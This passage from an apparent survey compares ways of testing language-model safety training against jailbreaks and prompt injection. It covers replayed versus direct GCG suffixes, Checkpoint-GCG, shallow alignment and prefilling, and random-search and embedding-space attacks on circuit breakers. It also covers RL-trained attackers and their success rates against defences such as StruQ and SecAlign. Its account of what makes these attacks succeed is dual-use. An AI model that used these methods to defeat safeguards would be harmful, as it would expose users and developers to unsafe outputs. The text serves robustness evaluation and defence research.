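|---|---|---|
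| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |

Both tests used the same target model weights. Replaying ordinary GCG attacks alone would suggest that Vicuna resists more than four attacks in five, but it resists only about one in eight of the modified attacks. Most of the improvement came from no longer requiring an unnatural opening, which alone raised the average success rate to 44.8%. Relaxing only the later tokens lowered the original average to 14.1%. Both changes together raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B itself from 31.5% to 85.2%, so the poor objective had also weakened the direct attack.

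None of the seven targets was descended from Llama 3. When Tan and colleagues used the same method on their task-tuned descendants, its success rate averaged 30.3%, against 21.9% for ordinary GCG. That is a much smaller gain, perhaps because they allowed 20 tokens where Yang, Zhang and colleagues had allowed 100. A transfer rate depends on the attack method as well as the target, so a developer who reports a low rate should say which method produced it and how well that method works on models known to be weak.

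### One edit, attacked four ways

A transfer gap is easiest to interpret when researchers search for attack suffixes on both the original and the edited model, then test each set on both. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) did this for six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They edited each model by inserting a ready-made sparse autoencoder at one middle layer without changing any weights, so their results don't test fine-tuning directly.

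A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $\mathbf h$ as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands, then rebuilds an approximation of them:

$$\mathbf z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf h+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The later layers receive $\hat{\mathbf h}$ instead of $\mathbf h$, so they lose any information that the chosen features did not capture. Researchers normally use these components to interpret a model. Saiyed and colleagues suspected that losing this information would disrupt adversarial suffixes.

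The median success rate of direct GCG fell from 55.0% on the unmodified models to 19.05% on the edited ones, while suffixes from unmodified models reached a median of only 7.5% on edited ones. A reader might conclude that replaying old suffixes understates the edited models' weakness by more than half. But the 7.5% covers 36 combinations of source and target, and in 30 of them the suffix came from a different model altogether, such as Mistral for an edited Llama. The individual results allow a like-for-like comparison on about 218 requests per model:

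| Model | Original, direct GCG | Edited, no suffix | Edited, suffix from its original | Edited, direct GCG | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | −12.6 |
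| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 6.5 |

With the right pairs, the median success rate is 13.9% for replayed suffixes and 20.0% for direct attacks. (One caption calls the 19.05% a transfer result, but these figures fit a direct attack better.) The difference is about six points, roughly half the gap between the headline medians, and it varies widely. On Gemma-2-9B, a tester who only replayed suffixes would have measured a 9.2% success rate, while a new search reached 38.1%.

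On both Llama models, suffixes found on the original model worked better than those found by searching directly on the fine-tuned model. On the edited Llama-3.1-8B, the suffixes from the direct search even produced fewer harmful answers than using no suffix, and on Mistral they made no difference. GCG evidently failed on these three models, so their low scores under direct attack are weak evidence of robustness.

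Saiyed and colleagues rule out gradient masking because gradients still pass through the inserted component. But those gradients can still be useless for choosing tokens, and their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B suggest this. Gradients at successive steps became far more alike (their cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80) and the loss was 31% higher, a pattern they call stagnation. They also tripled the search to 1,500 steps on 50 requests, but this did not make suffixes found on the original models work any better on the edited ones. This test again measures transfer, so it doesn't show what a longer search directly on the edited models would find.

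The same problem affects Saiyed and colleagues' advice on where to insert the component. On Qwen2.5-7B, replayed suffixes never worked with the component at layer 7 and worked 59.6% of the time with it at layer 23, about as often as on the unmodified model. They conclude that inserting it at earlier layers gives more robustness. But they compared layers using only replayed suffixes, so the differences may only reflect how much each insertion disrupts those suffixes. At layer 19, where they also ran a direct search on Qwen, replayed suffixes succeeded 32.4% of the time and the direct attack 38.2%.

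### Four generations of Gemma

Old attacks carry over even less well between successive releases of a product. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Google's Gemma chat models, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. The models differ in size, and the last two also accept images, so none is simply a fine-tuned version of the one before, and much more changes between them than in safety fine-tuning.

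Mitra used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search that needs only the model's replies. It stores the best prompt found so far for each combination of attack strategy, text encoding and category of harm. A prompt counted as successful if an 8-billion-parameter judge model classified the reply as both harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times on each model generation and replayed the stored prompts on the other three generations.

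The stored prompts succeeded 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% of the time on the models Mitra had evolved them against, Gemma 1 to Gemma 4 respectively. On other generations, they succeeded 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. The benchmark's harmful requests, sent as written, succeeded 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of the time on the four generations, so the evolved prompts lost most of their advantage on generations they weren't evolved against. On Gemma 3, prompts evolved against other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, less often than the requests as written.

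Replaying prompts would also not have shown that Gemma 3 was the weakest model. Prompts from other generations worked about as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 1, but the direct search broke Gemma 3 much more often than Gemma 1, and more often than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. With three runs per model, Mitra does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Gemma 4 had the lowest success rates for both replayed prompts and direct search.

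The comparison favors the direct attacks because each search tried about 10,000 prompts and kept the best for at most 288 slots, while each stored prompt got one attempt on another generation. The search also kept whatever the judge scored highest, which tends to collect the judge's false positives. In a sample of top-scoring replies, a larger judge agreed with 34 of 46 harmful labels. Even if a quarter of the direct successes were false positives, the gap on Gemma 3 would remain large.

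In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, 44% to 46% of prompts from other generations worked on Gemma 3 and 49% to 52% on Gemma 1. That looks like broad transfer, but most of the replies were harmless. Scoring transfer by refusals can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from checking for harm.

### Failed suffixes as starting points

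A suffix that fails on the fine-tuned model may still be close to one that works, which matters because GCG's result depends heavily on where its search starts. Researchers were already using this dependence in 2024. DeGCG splits the search into a first stage that doesn't depend on the harmful request and a second stage that adapts the resulting suffix to that request. Other teams started GCG on hard requests from suffixes that had worked on easy ones.

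Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Under Pressure*, an earlier version of their paper on auditing prompt-injection defences, used the name Checkpoint-GCG for their attack that carries a suffix through successive saved versions of a model. They compared it with ordinary GCG on the final model, using ten inputs for each defence:

| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
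|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Running ordinary GCG for more steps made no difference. On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, Checkpoint-GCG took about 5,000 steps per input, spread over 102 saved versions of the model. In the run the paper traces in detail, the suffix often became less effective on the next version, but a few more steps restored its effectiveness. When GCG started afresh on each version, it made some progress on the early ones but stalled near zero on the later ones. Working suffixes existed, but ordinary GCG couldn't find them when it started from a row of exclamation marks.

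Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues also optimised a single suffix on ten inputs for the same SecAlign model, and it worked on 79 of 198 other inputs. Finding it required privileged access to the saved versions, but anyone who obtained the suffix could paste it into a document.

Two other starting points gave 0% success on ten inputs. One was a suffix that had already broken the same defended model on a different input, and the other was repetitions of the desired output. The comparison did not test starting on the final model from a suffix that broke the original, which is the case most relevant to an outsider who has only the first and last versions. The change between those versions might be too large for GCG to recover from, in which case interpolating between their weights could help.

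Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues also tested refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 examples of refusals, then attacked it with suffixes of only three tokens. Ordinary GCG succeeded on two of ten harmful requests and Checkpoint-GCG on six. With so few requests, the difference could be chance, and the judge only checked responses against a list of refusal phrases. Ordinary GCG also ran for only 500 steps, fewer than in the prompt-injection tests. The extra steps made no difference in those tests, so some of Checkpoint-GCG's advantage probably comes from its starting point, but ten requests are too few to say how much.

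## Whether the kind of safety fine-tuning decides the result of a direct attack

A failed GCG search is easier to interpret if the same search succeeds on other models. When Meade and colleagues made this comparison, models that had learned to refuse only by copying example answers broke quickly, while most models with preference training were hard to break even when attacked directly. If the training method is the cause, a developer could predict much of a direct attack's result before running it.

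### The same search on many models

The study covers 13 released chat models, six of which had preference training for safety (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned several models themselves. They took 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and searched for a single 20-token suffix that would work on all 25. They ran each search three times, for up to 24 hours per run, and kept the suffix with the lowest loss. The searches averaged about 1,730 steps, over three times the usual 500. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged replies of up to 64 tokens. The score is the change in attack success rate (ASR) when the suffix is added.

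Plain requests hardly separated the two kinds of training. Saferpaca-7B gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time. DistilLlama2-7B, which Meade and colleagues made by training Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, did so 0.2% of the time, less often than the preference-trained Starling-7B-β (1.0%). The suffixes did separate them:

| Model | Safety training | Direct GCG, change in ASR | Replayed suffixes, change in ASR |
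|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preference | 0 points after 100 steps | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference | 0 points after 100 steps | 0 points |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Preference | 4 points after the full search | Close to 0 |
| Saferpaca-7B | Supervised | 40 points or more after 100 steps | High from the best source model |

DistilLlama2-7B and Vicuna-7B also passed 40 points within 100 steps. Meade and colleagues consider a rise of about 20 points large when a suffix is replayed on another model, because most suffixes add 50 points or less even on the model they came from. No suffix found on either Llama-2-7B-Chat or its 13-billion-parameter version worked reliably on the other.

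A suffix found for a supervised model also works on a wider range of requests. On the four supervised models that the paper examines most closely, the suffixes raised the ASR more on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests for hate speech, which the search had not included.

### Other explanations for the difference

The preference-trained models differ from the others in more than their training method. Several came from companies that had also paid people to attack them and used the findings to improve safety. DistilLlama2-7B has the same size and base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat and copied its refusals, but did not acquire its resistance to GCG, so neither size nor base model explains that resistance. But DistilLlama2-7B was trained on ordinary conversations, so the resistance could come from the data Meta used, the training method, or both.

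In one comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. The data was HH-RLHF, a public set of paired answers from Anthropic. Direct attacks succeeded against the DPO model just as quickly and about as often as against the supervised one. They suggest that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly.

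There is some evidence that the data is at fault. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had a language model check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs, and it rated 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. The labellers had often marked an answer down for being unhelpful, so in some pairs the rejected answer is a refusal and the preferred one complies. DPO on such pairs may teach a model little about refusing. The small experiment is therefore weak evidence against preference training, but the original claim still has no controlled test in its favour.

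GCG may also simply have failed on the larger models. Two of the three searches on Llama-2-13B-Chat produced no harmful answers, so the mean change of 4.0 points comes entirely from the third suffix, which must have worked on three of the 25 requests. The team also had trouble reproducing published results for other attacks. For BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token without gradients, the team measured an ASR of 36% on Vicuna-7B, while BEAST's designers reported 84%. On Vicuna-13B, the figures were 12% and 68%.

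Other attacks, and GCG in later tests, have since done much better on Llama-2-Chat. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a 65.6% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rate was 91% when Beyer and colleagues accounted for the whitespace token and gave each request its own suffix. The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues got the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, as well as Gemma-7B, to comply with nearly every request.

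Attacks on the model have also become cheaper. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes Soft-GCG, which gives every possible token at each position a score and adjusts all the scores by gradient descent, where GCG swaps one token at a time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it took about 2.5 minutes, against 81 for GCG on the same hardware, and succeeded more often. (The judge was the old list of refusal phrases, so both success rates are probably too high.)

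Llama-2-Chat was therefore never robust in the sense that security researchers use, but it took more effort to attack than the supervised models. A search that broke those models within 100 steps made almost no progress on Llama-2-13B-Chat in 24 hours, a difference that would matter to an attacker with a small budget.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues propose that such different models break because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer, a condition they call shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

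A refusal can depend on its opening words alone. The base model Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts like a refusal usually continues like one. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

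To see whether training does this, the researchers fed the same harmful answer $h$ to the chat model and its base model, one token at a time. At each position $t$ they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<t})\,\big\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<t})\big).$$

$D_t$ is zero when the chat model and the base model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, $D_t$ was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

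An extreme case shows why this matters. If $h_1$ is the first token of the harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Safety training can reduce the probability of a harmful reply to zero just by stopping the model from starting one, even if the model would always continue a harmful answer once it had begun. An attacker who gets such a model past the first token will then get the rest of the answer. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were written for Llama-2-7B-Chat, it gave a harmful reply 42% of the time. GCG changes the prompt to make the model write an affirmative opening itself, and its loss depends only on that opening.

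Neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF gives the model much reason to learn more than how to begin with a refusal. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. RLHF scores the model on its own replies, and once those begin with refusals, training hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer. Shallow alignment therefore affects preference-trained models too, and Llama-2-7B-Chat was the main example. Shallow alignment explains why GCG's objective works, but not why the supervised models broke so much sooner.

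The proposed remedy is to train on answers that start badly and recover. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 such examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The first term makes a refusal likely after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ is zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model's old answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$.

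| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After training on recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reply prefilled with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply prefilled with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prefilling attacks, which closely resemble the training examples, now seldom worked. GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five, so depth improves robustness but isn't enough to ensure it. The remedy was plain supervised fine-tuning, applied to a model that already had RLHF. At least here, the content of the examples mattered more than whether the loss compared pairs of answers.

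Later work suggests that a model's internal states may indicate harm well into an answer, even as the model continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal states at those markers could separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became easier as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens.

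### Supervised and preference training on newer models

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with supervised training on recovery examples in two newer models.

| Model | Further safety training | GCG | AutoDAN | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 30.7% | 19.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised | 14.3% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
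| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 13.3% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 19.0% | 9.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Supervised | 15.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO | 14.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |

Under GCG, the two methods came within a point of each other on both models. Meade and colleagues found a large difference between the methods with both direct and replayed suffixes, so this result conflicts with theirs in either case. The supervised versions did better against prefilled replies, but their training had included that attack.

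Zhao and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to its gradient. Let $r(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$, with $y^s$ the refusal and $y^h$ the harmful answer. DPO pushes the refusal up and the harmful answer down with a strength proportional to

$$\frac{r(y^h)^{\beta}}{r(y^s)^{\beta}+r(y^h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting, 0.5 in their experiments. The fraction starts at one half. Suppose the refusal has become 100 times more likely and the harmful answer 100 times less likely. The fraction is then 0.1 divided by 10.1, or about 1%, and learning nearly stops. A model can also get there mainly by making the harmful answer rarer, without learning to refuse firmly. After a harmful opening, the DPO models gave refusals an even lower probability than the original models had. Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO's changes were concentrated in the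 first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues had found for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Kumar and colleagues directly tested DPO on its own. They started from three chat models whose refusals had already been removed, so any safety had to come from the new training, and they filtered mislabelled answers out of the preference pairs. With standard DPO, Yi-1.5-9B gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain AdvBench requests. GCG suffixes transferred from the released version of the model worked 16.4% of the time. A random search on the fine-tuned model itself worked 38.3% of the time, although it tried only 1,280 suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 in a normal GCG run.

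So a preference-trained model can also look safe on plain requests but fail under a small direct attack, the pattern that Meade and colleagues associate with supervised training. The 22-point difference between the two attacks is only a rough estimate of the transfer gap, because the replay covered 398 requests and the random search 40, and the two sets of suffixes came from different methods.

The same researchers then kept the loss but sorted the training pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages, measuring each stage's progress from the model the previous stage produced. On Yi-1.5-9B, the random search's success rate fell from 38.3% to 5.8%. Across three models and five attacks, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, though PAIR did about equally well against both versions of Llama-3-8B. The new schedule also had more effect deeper in a harmful answer, lowering the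 log-probability of each token between the 20th and 100th by 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Two models trained with the same loss on the same pairs can evidently differ more under direct attack than the supervised and DPO models did in Zhao and colleagues' GCG tests.

In *Safety Instincts* (2025), preference training with DPO stopped more attacks than supervised fine-tuning on one model, 98.2% against 88.3%, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods. But an average can hide a serious weakness. DPO's average would be the same if 19 of the methods never worked and one worked 36% of the time.

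Supervised training also varies too much to have a single effect. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that it noticeably improved the safety of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning, but did almost nothing for Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. The paper also reports that the gain depended heavily on the dataset.

### Models trained to reason before refusing

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI used it with RLHF on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. If refusal normally depends on the first few words of the answer, several hundred tokens of reasoning might give the model more chances to recognize an unsafe request.

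*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports PAIR attacks on small models trained to imitate the safety reasoning of larger ones. PAIR's success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B was 68% with ordinary instruction tuning and 18% after this training. On Llama 3.2 1B, it fell only from 88% to 68%. A one-billion-parameter model may reason too poorly to benefit as much, but the two models also had different teachers, which could explain the difference.

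The most controlled comparison comes from Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They briefly trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct with supervised learning, then continued training it in four ways with the same prompts and about the same compute. The first version was trained to imitate more reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the second used DPO on ranked reasoning, the third used reinforcement learning with reasoning, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on answers alone. They attacked each model with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP, optimising every attack except PAP against that model.

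Averaged over the four attacks, reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions, and reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than copied reasoning. But copied reasoning did better than reinforcement learning without reasoning under GCG and worse under PAIR, so a developer who ran only one of these direct attacks could pick either method as the safer one.

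Some GCG suffixes made the model skip its reasoning or never finish it. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often the reasoning stayed intact, and how often the answer was harmful when it did:

| Attack | Training, both with reasoning | Reasoning intact | Harmful answers when intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Reinforcement learning | 68.7% | 7.2% |
| GCG | Supervised | 91.9% | 17.3% |
| PAIR | Reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 5.6% |
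| PAIR | Supervised | 94.8% | 27.0% |

GCG disrupted the reinforcement-learning model's reasoning far more often than the other model's, but the reinforcement-learning model still gave fewer harmful answers overall, about 10% compared with 18%. Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts, so this comparison is much better controlled than one between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Saferpaca-7B.

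DPO is a preference method, but in this study it behaved much like supervised training, and neither became much safer when the researchers added further harmful prompts. The important difference may instead be whether the model learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, or from a fixed set of answers. That would fit the resistance of Llama-2-Chat, which had RLHF, and the quick failure of the 1.3-billion-parameter DPO model. This is a guess from a few small models, and Kumar and colleagues' staged training shows that DPO can do much better than its standard form.

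The GCG scores for reasoning models should be read with particular caution. Kim and colleagues searched for suffixes that would make the model give a harmful answer where its reasoning should begin, because finding a suffix that still works after several hundred tokens of reasoning would take too much computation. They note that an attacker could instead target the first words of a line of reasoning that leads to a harmful answer, but they did not try this.

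Refusal in larger reasoning models still depends on how the reply begins. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that attack text placed at the start of GPT-OSS-120B's reply produced harmful answers 9.5% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the same text at the end of the user's request had almost no effect. The attacker must control the reply, which anyone running the open weights can do.

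GPT-OSS-20B also shows how much the result of a direct attack can depend on the attack used. The short GCG search by Tan, Li and colleagues had an ASR of 4.0%, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached 94%. The two tests used different requests and judges, but those differences are very unlikely to explain the 90-point gap.

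## Whether robust results survive attacks designed for the defence

A white-box attack, like a transfer attack, can overstate a model's robustness, as GCG did on the edited Llama models that Saiyed and colleagues tested. The best way to check a failed attack is to attack the same model again with a method that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Researchers have since tested several seemingly strong defences this way, and most did badly.

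### Gradients that mislead the search

In gradient masking, a defence prevents a gradient search from finding attacks that would still work. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine image defences they examined depended on it. Some defences include a step with no derivative, so the gradient is missing or wrong. Some change the image at random before classifying it, so each gradient is computed on a differently altered image. Others run a network many times in a row, so the gradient vanishes or explodes across the many layers. Training can also unintentionally produce a model whose gradients point the wrong way.

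An attacker who knows the cause can usually work around it. Athalye and Carlini replaced the missing gradient of Pixel Deflection with an approximate one. If the defence applies a random change $t$ to an image $x$, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of $t$, because

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big].$$

The averaged gradient shows how to change the classifier's average output, which is what the attacker cares about.

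Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a gradient attack may have failed because of masking:

- A single step along the gradient works better than many small steps.
- An attack without gradients works better than one that uses them.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random guessing, with 100,000 or more tries, finds successes that the gradient attack missed.
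- A looser limit on the size of the change doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign needs careful interpretation for attacks on text. PAIR beat GCG by more than 40 points on R2D2, but PAIR can rewrite the whole request while GCG can only add a short suffix, so the difference is weak evidence about R2D2's gradients. The comparison is fairer when both attacks choose from the same set of suffixes, as they did when replayed suffixes beat a new GCG search on the edited Llama models.

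### Random search on images and text

An attack that never computes a gradient can't be misled by one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed one for images that reads only the score $f_k(x)$ the classifier gives to each class $k$. If $y$ is the correct class, the attack tries to lower the margin

$$L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x),$$

which turns negative once the classifier prefers a wrong class. At each step, the attack picks a square patch at a random position and shifts its colours as far as the limit allows. It keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, much as a gradient attack takes smaller steps near the end.

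The researchers tested post-averaging, a defence that classifies random points around an image and averages the results. Under a standard white-box gradient attack, the defended classifier kept 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 76.1% on the larger ImageNet. Under random search with the same limit on pixel changes, accuracy fell to 15.8% and 0.4%. The defence had hardly made the classifier more robust, at least on ImageNet, but a tester who ran only the white-box attack would have thought it excellent.

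Repeating a gradient attack from many starting points can sometimes make up for poor gradients. On handwritten digits, one run of the gradient attack left a model defended with clean logit pairing at 62.4% accuracy. The same attack with 10,000 random restarts lowered accuracy to 4.1%, and a single run of random search, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 6.1%.

Random search also provides evidence in favour of adversarial training. On a well-known classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel, it left accuracy at 88.25%, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack. Because two very different searches gave nearly the same result, hidden gradients are unlikely to explain the robustness. But this result holds only for the kind of change used in training. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead limited the total size of the change, so that the attacker could alter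 a few pixels a lot, random search cut the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, while the gradient attack left it at 36.0% even after 100 restarts. Testing with gradients alone would have greatly overstated the protection against this second kind of attack.

In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, three of the four designers of Square Attack, used random search to optimise prompt suffixes against language models. They also adapted the rest of the prompt to each model. R2D2, for example, had resisted GCG but was very sensitive to prompts that contain worked examples, and with such a prompt they got it to comply with every request they tested. This early result showed that a model could learn to resist an optimiser during training and still fail against an attacker who studied it.

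### A better embedding-space attack on circuit breakers

Circuit breakers scramble the model's internal states on harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that an embedding-space attack on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers succeeded only 9.6% of the time. That rate looks too low, because an attack that may change the input vectors without limit ought to succeed nearly every time. The attack was probably weak, since it reached only 80.4% even on the unprotected model.

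Schwinn and Simon Geisler made three changes to the original attack. They replaced its optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a very large or very small gradient no longer disrupts the search. They started from an ordinary English instruction instead of a row of the letter x, which had led the model to write the affirmative opening and then carry on with more x's. Finally, they had the model write a reply after every five steps of the search, for a total of 20 replies per request, and counted the request as broken if any reply was harmful.

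| Embedding-space attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler don't report separate figures for the optimiser and the starting point, which together account for about 42 points on each model without extra computation. The remaining 43 to 48 points come from taking more replies. To check that this gain didn't come from false alarms, they read a sample of replies and found one false alarm, on a request that had also drawn harmful replies. They also found three harmful replies among 20 that the judge had passed as harmless, so the judge probably didn't inflate the result.

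The same attack also succeeded every time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Because every model failed, the test can refute a claim that circuit breakers are robust to this attack, but it can't show whether they are better or worse than other training. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks unrealistically strong for judging closed models, whose users can send only text. They think the attacks matter mainly for open models, and otherwise recommend them as a sanity check. Their result doesn't show how well circuit breakers withstand text attacks.

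### An attacker that learns from its failures

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. Three of the twelve change the model's weights: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. The attacker is a language model with no safety training. It is given the section of the research paper that explains the defence, and it writes a prompt for a harmful request. It then receives the reply and a score, reasons about what failed and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions for each request, training shifts the attacker's weights towards the attempts that scored best.

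PAIR also uses a language model to rewrite requests, yet it had succeeded only 7.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. The number of attempts surely explains part of the difference, and the attacker here also knew how the defence worked. The score probably matters too. It combines a safety classifier's verdict with the probability that the defended model gives to a harmful answer, so the attacker can tell which of two refused prompts came closer to working. A score like this might also help against activation consistency training, which limited a similar attacker to a 1% success rate.

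An attacker trained to maximise a score may also learn to exploit flaws in the score. Against StruQ, the attacker learned that a model is likely to echo a string repeated many times, which raised the score without revealing much about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. When they used a better score, the attacker still succeeded in every StruQ case they tried.

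### What the prompt-injection results add

StruQ and Meta SecAlign defend against prompt injection, a different problem from the one refusal training addresses. In a jailbreak, the user wants something the developer has forbidden, and the model should recognise the harm and refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads for the user, and the model should ignore it and carry on with the user's task. The hidden instruction may look harmless, such as a request to invite someone to a chat channel, so the model has to learn whose instructions to follow, whereas refusal training teaches it which requests are harmful. Testers can also measure an attack's success more easily, because they only have to check whether the model carried out the hidden instruction.

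The results are still useful here because Nasr and colleagues ran the same two attacks on Meta SecAlign and on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Meta fine-tuned to make it. The first was a fixed template from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The second was an evolutionary search, limited to 800 queries per case, in which one language model rewrites the most promising injections and another grades the results.

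| | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 35% | 5% |
| Search on the tested model | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success | 14 | 37 |

(Meta SecAlign's designers had reported 2% for fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The 5% comes from the 80 cases used for the search.)

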